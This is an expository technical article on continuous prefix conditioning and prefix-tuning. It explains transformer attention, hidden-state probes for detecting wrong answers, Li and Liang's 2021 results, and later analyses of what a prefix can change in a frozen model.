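# Continuous prefix conditioning: giving a language model hidden-state evidence as learned vectors

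## How a language model processes vectors

Continuous prefix conditioning steers or informs a language model by placing a prefix, which is a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), before the text. It lets a model that reads text receive information that exists only as a vector, such as the internal state of another language model at the moment it answered a question. One could describe that state in the prompt, but the description would lose whatever the words left out. Prefix methods instead put vectors where the model would otherwise receive words. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the original method, which trains one prefix for each task. Later researchers computed a new prefix for each input, for instance from the hidden states of a model whose answers they wanted to check.

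### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. The model has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a token's embedding, a vector of numbers the model learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For English-to-German translation, it used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers.

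The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the current vector at every position, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. In large models, it can be tens of thousands of numbers wide. A hidden state, or activation, is the value of this total at one token position and one layer. The small model used in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 hidden states at each position, counting the embedding, with 2,048 numbers in each. That makes about 59,000 numbers at the last token of a question, before the model has generated a word.

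According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it contains the information the model needs to predict the next token, and a final matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

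### Attention

Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A prefix acts on the text through attention.

The attention calculation multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values are the content that the weights blend. To find the output at one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with each key $k_j$ (it multiplies matching entries and adds them up). It divides the result by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. A softmax then turns these scores into weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted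 average of the values $v_j$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

This example uses invented numbers to compute the output at "bank" in "the river bank". Each key has four entries, so the divisor is 2, and each value has two entries.

| Token | Dot product with the query | Score | $e$ to the score | Weight | Value |
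|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| river | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The output is 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10), or (6.74, 2.54). About two thirds of the weight is on "river", so most of what attention adds at "bank" comes from that word. Steps like this can lead the hidden state at "bank" to represent the side of a river rather than a lender. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and used another matrix to return the combined result to the full width.

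In a model that generates text, a mask also sets the weight of every later position to zero, so "river" cannot draw on a "bank" that comes after it. Information therefore flows only from left to right, and every later position can draw on what is at the front of the sequence.

### Vectors that match no word

The calculation in the river example would work the same way on vectors that did not come from words. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values can multiply any vector of the right length, and the softmax can be applied to any resulting scores. Only the embedding table needs a token, and it is used before the first layer. A programmer can therefore skip the table and supply a vector directly, and the layers will process it like any other.

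Even with ordinary text, a language model's layers process vectors that are not rows of the embedding table. Vaswani and colleagues add to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position, so their first layer receives the sum. Each later layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed further. The table's 37,000 rows are points in a 512-dimensional space, and a search can also find vectors elsewhere in that space. Li and Liang therefore call a prompt of freely chosen vectors "strictly more expressive" than a prompt of real words, because it can use any word embedding as well as vectors that match no word.

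A language model may not make good use of an arbitrary vector. Its layers were trained on vectors that came from text, so a different kind of vector may well produce an output that is well defined but useless. Hidden states from another model are a hard case. They may have the wrong length, and even if the length is right, their entries do not correspond to the receiving model's entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave a model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason why the seventeenth entry should mean the same thing in two models. The hidden states therefore have to be converted, and in practice a trained component does this.

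### Frozen models

The usual way to adapt a language model to a task is full fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to make the desired output more probable, so each task needs its own modified copy of the entire model. Li and Liang give the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 as 175 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes 350 gigabytes, so a company with a hundred tasks would have to store 35 terabytes.

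Researchers therefore looked for ways to train only a few parameters. They freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and train a small added part. Gradients still pass through a frozen model, and they give the effect of an input vector on the output just as they do for a weight. An optimiser can therefore adjust vectors at the front of the text until the model produces the wanted output more often. One stored copy of the model then serves every task. Freezing also makes experiments easier to interpret, because any change in the model's answers must come from the added part.

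### What hidden states might add

The reader model is the language model that receives the vectors and answers in text. When the vectors come from another language model, that model is the target model, and its hidden states are the evidence. Some studies call the reader a verifier if it judges answers, or an activation oracle if it answers questions about the hidden states. The target and reader may be copies of the same model or different models.

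All this effort is worthwhile only if hidden states contain information that the text does not. They might, because at each step a model reduces thousands of numbers to a single token and the text keeps only that token, so intermediate results can be lost. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example, in which the company's model Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers could detect it in the hidden states partway through the layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", which shows that the answer depended on a step that the text left out.

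The simplest general test for such information is a linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states from many inputs and label each one with the property of interest, such as whether the model's answer was right. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the label:

$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one trained weight for each of its entries, $b$ is a trained constant, and the sigmoid converts the result into a probability. A weighted sum can do very little computing of its own, so if it predicts the label on new inputs, the property was probably already in the hidden state in a form that is easy to extract. The new inputs must be kept separate from the training data. Because hidden states from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)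 puts all the states from one question in either the training set or the test set.

That experiment also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a probe. The researchers copied hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would recover the right answer. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% did on average, so a detector that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time without detecting anything. The usual measure is therefore AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of wrong answers gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two right ones. It ranks three of the four pairs of wrong and right answers correctly, so its AUROC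 is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the positive cases are.

Probes can recover a great deal of information from hidden states. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that take images as well as text whether a certain object was in a picture, and required a one-word reply. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and the number of objects that the question never mentioned. Two things limit what one can infer from this. A probe shows that information is available, as the researchers note, not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as the exchange of "spider" for "ant". Also, everything the probes recovered was already in the picture, so anyone who has the picture has the same information.

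Whether an answer is correct is a more interesting property because it can't be looked up in the input. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They ranked the answers in two ways: with a linear classifier on the hidden states, and with the probabilities the model assigned, either to the answer or to the statement that the answer was true. Their score was the share of right–wrong pairs in the correct order, which is much like an AUROC for each question. The classifier scored higher for every model, by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar pattern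 for numbers. A linear model with a few dozen labelled samples often estimated statistics better from the hidden states than the language model did in its text.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found much less in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*. They used the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers as a detector in 12 models. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the detector did worse than the best score based on the answer letters in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. However, it beat cloze scoring, which rates each option by the probability of its wording, in 34 of the 36. Much of the disagreement with Gekhman and colleagues may therefore depend on which output score the hidden states are compared with. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the detector did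 better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points.

A reader model usually receives the text as well as the vectors, so what matters is how much hidden states add to the other evidence. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured this by adding hidden states to a strong detector built from the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. When models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, AUROC for Llama rose by 0.4 percentage points. There was little left to gain because the identifiers were so revealing; for Qwen, the other model in the study, they alone gave an AUROC of 98.3%. On multiple-choice questions, the gain for Llama was 6.0 points, or 3.9 when the detector also had the full text of the response. These gains are real, but far smaller than a probe's performance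 on its own would suggest.

Using different models as target and reader adds another complication. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. On standard evaluations, the model's own states gave no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If so, a probe can do well by detecting how hard a question is, and a capable reader model may be able to judge that from the question alone.

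## The original prefix-tuning method and its results

Li and Liang, at Stanford University, proposed prefix tuning in January 2021 to avoid storing a fine-tuned copy of a language model for every task. Researchers only later used prefixes to pass hidden states from one model to another. Li and Liang tested the method on two kinds of writing. The first was table-to-text generation, in which a model turns a short list of facts into prose. For example, given "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", it should write something like "Starbucks serves coffee." The second was summarising news articles. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 for the tables and BART for the articles. Both models are small by current standards. GPT-2 Medium, the version in their main comparison, has 345 million parameters.

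### From written prompts to trained vectors

The idea for prefix-tuning came from prompting. The words at the start of a text affect what a language model predicts next, so "Obama" becomes much more probable after "Barack". Li and Liang reasoned that some longer context might similarly steer a model through a whole task without changing its weights. A person could probably follow a written instruction such as "summarize the following table in one sentence", but GPT-2 and BART failed with such instructions in preliminary experiments, and only the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. Solved examples can also be added to the prompt, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far too few for a training set of thousands of examples.

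A computer could search for a better instruction than a person would write. However, gradient descent works by making small changes, and a word such as "summarize" cannot be changed slightly. Li and Liang therefore dropped the requirement that the context consist of words and trained it as vectors, whose entries an optimiser can shift by any amount.

Li and Liang put trained vectors at every layer of the model. The simplest alternative is to put them only at the input, from which their effect spreads up through the layers and rightward to later tokens. Using every layer gives the optimiser more parameters to adjust. It also shortens the path from the prefix to the text, because a vector at layer 20 acts on the text at that layer directly, without first passing through 19 layers.

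### How the method works

GPT-2 processes the sequence [PREFIX; x; y], where x is the input (the table) and y is the output (the description). Because the prefix comes first, it can affect both how the model processes the table and which words the model writes.

At an ordinary position, the model computes its activations from the token there and from the activations to the left. A prefix position has no token, and the model computes nothing there. It copies the activations from a trainable matrix $P_\theta$, which has one row for each prefix position:

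$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if position } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the concatenated activations of all layers at position $i$, and $h_{<i}$ is the activations at all earlier positions. The token at position $i$ is $z_i$, the model's frozen weights are $\phi$, and the trainable parameters are $\theta$. In GPT-2, each row of the matrix holds a key and a value for every layer, since attention at later positions uses only the keys and values from earlier ones. A prefix position needs no query because the model never uses its output.

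BART has two parts, an encoder that processes the article and a decoder that generates the summary. Li and Liang gave each part its own prefix, so the full sequence is [PREFIX; x; PREFIX′; y].

The training objective is the same as in full fine-tuning, which is to make the correct output as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i \in y} \log p(z_i \mid h_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the output tokens, so making the table itself easier to predict does not increase it. Suppose the correct description has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The sum of the logarithms is −3.22. If a change to the prefix raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the sum rises to −1.27. Full fine-tuning adjusts $\phi$ to increase the sum, whereas prefix tuning adjusts $\theta$.

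The model receives the same prefix with every table. Li and Liang contrasted this with earlier work by Subramani and colleagues, who had searched, for each sentence, for a vector that would make a frozen model reproduce it. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls a prompt static if it is essentially the same for every input and dynamic if it is generated for each one. By these definitions, Li and Liang's prefix is static, while one computed from hidden states is dynamic.

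Li and Liang ran into trouble when they trained $P_\theta$ directly. Training was unstable, the results were slightly worse, and a great deal depended on the learning rate and the starting values. They therefore trained a narrower matrix $P'_\theta$, along with a feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that expands each of its rows to full size:

$$P_\theta[i,:] = \text{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

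The narrow matrix has one row per prefix position, like the full one, but only 512 columns for the table tasks and 800 for summarisation. This reparametrisation changes which numbers the optimiser adjusts, but not the form of the prefix the model receives. After training, one can run the MLP once on each row, save the full-size prefix, and discard the MLP and the narrow matrix.

### The size of a prefix

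One can work out the number of stored parameters from the shape of the model. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, list 24 layers and a width of 1,024 for the version with 345 million parameters. Each prefix position has a key and a value at each layer, so it takes

$$24 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 49{,}152 \text{ numbers.}$$

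Li and Liang report about 250,000 prefix parameters for two of their table datasets, E2E and WebNLG, and about 500,000 for the third, DART. Their appendix gives prefix lengths of 5 positions for the first two and 10 for DART, which work out to 245,760 and 491,520 parameters, matching the rounded totals. These are 0.07% and 0.14% of the model's parameters, which Li and Liang round to 0.1%. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller prefix takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 690 megabytes for a copy of the model.

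Training involves many more parameters than the prefix itself contains. A single matrix that expands 512 numbers to 49,152 has about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the five-position prefix it helps to produce. The time saved was also modest, because the frozen layers still have to run on every example and pass gradients back to the prefix. On 22,000 examples, one pass through the data took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and about 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning.

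The main practical benefit comes after training, when a server can handle requests for different tasks in the same batch by placing the right prefix before each request. Li and Liang suggested giving each user a personal prefix, trained only on that user's data. An operator could then remove a user by deleting their prefix, and one user's data would not affect another user's output.

### Results on full datasets

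The three table datasets differ in breadth. E2E has about 50,000 examples, all describing restaurants. WebNLG has 22,000 examples in 14 categories, such as monuments and politicians, and its test set includes five categories absent from the training data. DART has 82,000 examples and draws on Wikipedia tables on any subject.

Li and Liang compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning, fine-tuning only the top two layers, and adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted between the layers of a frozen model. They tested adapters with 3% as many parameters as the model, and with 0.1% to match the prefix. The table gives BLEU scores for GPT-2 Medium. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely the short word sequences in an output match those in descriptions written by people.

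| Method | Parameters trained | E2E | WebNLG, familiar categories | WebNLG, new categories | WebNLG, all | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Top two layers | Top two layers only | 68.1 | 53.6 | 18.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Adapter | 3% | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
| Adapter | 0.1% | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 50.2 | 42.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.1% | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

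Prefix tuning's clearest advantage was over an adapter of equal size, which it beat by 3.4 points on E2E, 4.9 on WebNLG and 4.0 on DART, an average of 4.1. An adapter with thirty times as many parameters trailed by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is less clear. Prefix-tuning was 1.5 points ahead on E2E, but E2E hardly distinguishes between methods, since training only the top two layers scored about as well as training the whole model. On DART the difference was 0.2 points. Prefix-tuning's 8.6-point lead on WebNLG came entirely from the new categories, although full fine-tuning was 1.3 points better on familiar ones. Li and Liang call the overall result "comparable", which seems right.

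Prefix tuning did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on summarisation. The XSUM dataset has 225,000 BBC articles, each with a summary of about 23 words. Summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. Full fine-tuning of BART scored 37.25, a figure Li and Liang took from the original BART paper. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05, so making the prefix twenty times larger closed a little under half of the gap. Li and Liang suggested three possible reasons for the weaker result: XSUM has about four times as many examples as the table datasets, its inputs are 17 times longer, and picking out the main point of an article may be harder than restating a table. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

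Li and Liang also tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Prefix tuning scored 70.3 on E2E, against 68.5 for full fine-tuning, and 46.7 on DART, against 47.0. They saw this as a sign that the method might work on far larger models such as GPT-3. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that on modern models it consistently does worse than LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to chosen weight matrices.

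### Small training sets and new topics

Li and Liang expected a prefix to have an advantage when training data is scarce. To test this, they drew training sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples from E2E and XSUM. They drew five sets of each size and trained on each twice, so every reported score is an average over ten models. Prefix-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the training sets grew.

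One table in the paper's samples describes The Eagle, a cheap riverside coffee shop that serves Chinese food and has an "average" customer rating. After training on 100 or 200 examples, the fine-tuned model wrote that the rating was low, while the prefix-tuned model gave it correctly. Both methods tended to leave facts out when they had few examples. With 50, the prefix-tuned model mentioned neither the rating nor the location.

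The other test used topics that were missing from the training data. For summarisation, Li and Liang trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, where prefix tuning scored 31.51 in ROUGE-L and full fine-tuning 30.26. When they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news sections, such as health and technology, the scores were 31.47 and 31.15. The gap was much wider on the new WebNLG categories, where prefix tuning scored 45.6 BLEU and full fine-tuning 27.7, but it depended heavily on the model. With GPT-2 Large, prefix tuning scored 47.7 on the new categories and full fine-tuning 43.1, so the lead fell from 17.9 points to 4.6.

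Adapters also did well on the new WebNLG categories. The 3% adapter scored 48.3, higher than the prefix, and even the 0.1% adapter came within half a point of the prefix. Since adapters and prefixes both leave the original weights unchanged, freezing the model is a more likely cause of the advantage over fine-tuning than anything specific to prefixes. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights to fit nine categories may make it lose some of the breadth it gained from general text. Li and Liang favoured this explanation but called the reason an open question.

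Prefix tuning scored better on new topics, but its output was still unreliable. Li and Liang observed that prefix tuning more often left facts out and full fine-tuning more often stated false ones, though both methods did both. For example, one WebNLG input concerns the cruise ship AIDAstella, whose owner is the Italian company Costa Crociere. The fine-tuned model wrote that the Costa Rican government owned the ship, and the model with a prefix gave the owner as "the Costa Rican tourist resort of Genoa".

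### Which parts of the design mattered

Li and Liang also ran ablations, changing one part of the method to see how much it contributed. Scores fell most when they trained vectors only at the input and let the frozen layers compute the rest. On E2E, this embedding-only version scored 48.1 BLEU with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, compared with 69.7 for the full method.

Li and Liang concluded that the input layer alone is not expressive enough. However, the embedding-only version was also much smaller: ten input vectors contain 10,240 numbers, and matching the size of the five-position prefix would take 240 vectors. Going from ten vectors to twenty did not help, so a shortage of parameters is probably not the whole explanation. Because free vectors are more expressive than real words, Li and Liang treated the embedding-only score as an upper bound on what any search over real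 words could achieve. The bound holds for the best possible vectors, which gradient descent may not find.

Later evidence also favours the deeper layers. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) adapted the every-layer design to classification and to labelling the words in a text. They tried adding prefixes to only some of the 24 layers of BERT-large, an earlier language model. For the same number of layers, prefixes near the output always worked better than prefixes near the input. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, prefixes in layers 17 to 24 alone did almost as well as prefixes in all 24.

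Position in the sequence mattered less than depth. Li and Liang moved the trained activations from the front to between the input and the output, [x; INFIX; y]. On E2E, this scored 67.9 with one position, 67.2 with ten and 66.7 with twenty, slightly worse than the prefix. The drop makes sense because the causal mask prevents activations placed after the table from changing how the model processes it, so they can only affect what it writes afterwards. A single infix position still did far better than twenty vectors at the input layer.

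Performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for table-to-text, then dropped slightly. Prefixes beyond that length fitted the training data better but the test data worse, a usual sign of overfitting. Prefix length had almost no effect on speed, because a graphics processor computes attention over the whole prefix in parallel. Liu and colleagues also found that the best length depends on the task, with fewer than 20 positions for simple classification and around 100 for labelling.

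The prefix's starting values made a large difference when data was scarce. Random values gave poor results that varied widely from run to run. Li and Liang got much better results by running real words through the frozen model and initializing the prefix with the resulting activations. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but even unrelated words worked better than random values. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from starting with activations of a kind the model normally produces, and only slightly from what the words mean.

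Li and Liang introduced the MLP as a practical fix, without a theory of why it helped. Le, Nguyen and colleagues proposed one in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024). When an optimiser trains the key and value of a prefix position separately, it has to find a pair that work well together. The MLP links them from the start by computing both from the same row of the narrow matrix.

Le and colleagues analysed a simplified attention head as a problem of estimating unknown vectors from $n$ examples. If the keys and values are separate, the error may shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$. If they share a source, it shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ in the best case. Going from a thousand examples to a million would halve $1/\log n$ and make $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ about 22 times smaller.

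In their experiments, prefix tuning scored 69.9 BLEU on E2E with the MLP and 68.0 without it. The difference was larger on XSUM, where ROUGE-L was 34.36 with the MLP and 29.89 without it. They also applied prefixes to an image classification model, and its average accuracy on five datasets was 88.3% with the MLP and 82.3% without it. A version with no MLP, which derived both the key and the value from one trained vector, also beat separate vectors on all five datasets. This supports their view that the sharing matters, and not just the MLP's extra parameters.

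In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the MLP consistently improved results on RTE and the labelling dataset CoNLL04, but it made little difference or worsened results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and CoNLL12, another labelling dataset.

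## What a prefix can and cannot change in a frozen model

Li and Liang showed that a prefix can steer a frozen model, but their experiments did not establish how far. Part of the answer follows from the attention formula. The rest depends on how later layers process the change the prefix makes, which researchers have disagreed about.

### The share of attention a prefix takes

An attention head is one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer. He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that a prefix splits the output of a head into two parts. Take one position in the text. Let $E_T$ be the sum of $e$ to the score over all the text positions it can attend to, and $E_P$ the same sum over the prefix positions. Without a prefix, the head returns $o_T$, the weighted average of the text values. Multiplying $o_T$ by $E_T$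 undoes the division in the softmax, and the same holds for $o_P$, the weighted average of the prefix values. When the softmax covers both groups, the output is therefore

$$\frac{E_T\,o_T + E_P\,o_P}{E_T + E_P} = (1-\lambda)\,o_T + \lambda\,o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{E_P}{E_P + E_T}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of attention that the prefix receives. The equation is exact.

Suppose a prefix of 16 vectors precedes 400 text tokens and all the scores are equal. Then $\lambda$ is 16/416, or about 3.8%, and the output is 96.2% of the original plus 3.8% of the prefix average. Real scores are rarely equal, and the exponential magnifies small differences between them. If every prefix key scored 3 higher than every text key, each prefix position would count about 20 times as much as a text token, and $\lambda$ would rise to 45%. The scores also depend on the query, so the same prefix's share can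 vary widely from one word to the next.

The river example from the first section shows both parts. The output at "bank" was (6.74, 2.54). Add one prefix position with a score of 2 and a value of (−5, 5):

| Position | $e$ to the score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefix | 7.39 | none | 0.400 |
| the | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| river | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.400 |
| bank | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.147 |

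Now $\lambda$ is 0.40, and the output is 0.60 × (6.74, 2.54) + 0.40 × (−5, 5), or about (2.05, 3.52). The output has changed a great deal, but "river" still gets 2.7 times as much weight as "bank".

Because $e$ to any power is positive, $\lambda$ is never exactly zero. Even a prefix whose values are all zero reduces the contribution of the text. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically, representing each method as the set of models it can reach. The set for prefix tuning does not include the original model.

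The number of prefix positions limits what the prefix can add. The prefix average is a mixture of the same stored values whatever the text, so five positions can add only mixtures of five vectors. He and colleagues point out that this limit no longer applies when the prefix has at least as many positions as the head's output has entries, which is 64 in a transformer with a width of 512 and eight heads.

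### The argument that a prefix only adds a bias

He et al. used this equation to compare methods. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used the same algebra in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to argue that prefix tuning is weaker than full fine-tuning.

The researchers start from the score between two text tokens, which depends only on the vectors at those positions and on the query and key matrices. At the first layer, a prefix changes none of these, because the matrices are frozen and the text vectors come straight from the embedding table. The scores among text tokens therefore stay the same, and the prefix only increases the softmax denominator. Every text token's weight is multiplied by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so the ratios between these weights don't change. In their example, if "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in the text, no prefix can change that.

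The value matrix is frozen too, so the text contributes its original output, scaled down. The prefix contributes its stored values. If it has only one position, this contribution always points in the same direction, and the text affects only its size. Petrov and colleagues therefore call it a bias. Full fine-tuning can change all three matrices, so it can alter both the pattern of attention and what the head extracts from each token. (A prefix computed for each input obeys the same equation, but its values differ between inputs, so the bias can contain information about the input.)

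A longer prefix could in principle add a different mixture for each text. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, the division of attention among the prefix positions hardly changed from one input to another, so a long prefix acted much like a single constant vector. They suggest that this is because each prefix vector has to meet two competing requirements, a key that attracts attention and a value that pushes the output in a useful direction. That explanation fits their version of the method, in which one trained vector at each layer supplies both the key and the value. However, Li and Liang's stored prefix has separate numbers for the two, and Le and colleagues found that linking them during training helps, so the cause is uncertain.

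The algebra is correct, but it covers only a single layer whose text inputs the prefix has not changed, and strictly only the first layer meets that condition. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the result in the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The prefix left the relative attention among the text tokens unchanged and added a bias in a constant direction.

### Tests on constructed tasks

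Petrov and colleagues tested whether the limit matters in practice by training small transformers on tasks with known solutions. The simplest, with one layer and one head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order by attending to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires the opposite attention pattern, which the model learned with full fine-tuning but not with a one-position prefix.

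A second kind of model was trained on four tasks at once: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix could select any of them. The next experiment tested two new tasks on a model with 40 layers. One combined familiar skills, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. The other, double histogram, replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

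| Original training | Target task | Accuracy with prefix tuning | Accuracy with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up (1 layer, 1 head) | Sort down | 0% | 85%, full fine-tuning |
| Four tasks (1 layer, 4 heads) | Any one of the four | 90–98% | |
| Four tasks (40 layers, 4 heads) | Sort up, then add one | 93% | |
| Four tasks (40 layers, 4 heads) | Double histogram | 1% | |
| Four tasks (4 layers, 4 heads) | Double histogram | 0% | 92%, LoRA |

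Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can elicit or combine skills the model already has, but may not be able to teach it a new one. They suggest that the model works on all four tasks in parallel and that the bias determines which answer the feed-forward network uses. In the one-layer model, the attention outputs for different inputs formed a separate cluster for each prefix, as this explanation predicts.

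The comparison with LoRA is the most informative of these tests. LoRA had exactly as many trainable parameters as the 12-position prefix, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the prefix's failure to count. LoRA learned to count even though it changed only the feed-forward networks, leaving the query and key matrices frozen, as they were with the prefix. The main obstacle may be the kind of change a prefix makes. A LoRA update multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, so its effect depends on that vector, whereas a prefix adds a nearly constant vector at every position.

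These are toy models, and failing to train a prefix does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Petrov and colleagues stated that prefix tuning is "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and cannot learn tasks that need new attention patterns. The version published at the ICLR 2024 conference reflects these limits in its weaker wording, which is that prefix tuning is "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

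### What happens in later layers

The first layer's output feeds the second, so a bias at one layer changes the queries and keys at the next. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's original output at position $i$, let $\mu$ be the value of a one-position prefix, and suppose for simplicity that the prefix takes the same share $\lambda$ everywhere. The second layer receives $(1-\lambda)t_i + \lambda\mu$. If $H$ combines its query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

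$$(1-\lambda)^2\,t_i^\top H t_j + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda^2\,\mu^\top H\mu$$

with the usual scaling left out. The first term is the original score, slightly reduced. The last two are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The second term can change which token gets the most attention, because it raises the score of any token whose key matches $\mu$.

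Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that the original scores at the second layer are 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank". The first term reduces them to 1.62 and 0.81. If $\mu^\top H t_j$ is 0 for "river" and 20 for "bank", the second term adds 1.8 to "bank", raising its score to 2.61, above the 1.62 for "river". So a prefix can change relative attention one layer later, but in this simplified case it raises the score for "bank" by the same amount whichever word is attending to it. A change to $H$ itself, which full fine-tuning can make, could favour "bank" for some attending words and not for others. In a real model, feed-forward networks and dozens of further layers can turn the bias into a more complicated effect.

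Wang and colleagues found that prefix tuning considerably changed how LLaMA2-7B-Chat distributed attention among the text tokens, though the model still did badly on the task. They measured this on one example from each of two datasets by taking the final layer's attention weights, removing those on the prefix and rescaling the rest. They also compared internal representations, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models represent a set of inputs in the same way. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the similarity to the original model was 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 after prefix tuning with 32 positions. They conclude that an inability to alter attention cannot be why prefix tuning does badly on deep models. This is compatible with the algebra of Petrov and colleagues, which concerns a single layer, but it weakens the explanation Petrov and colleagues drew from it.

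### When a prefix can produce any function

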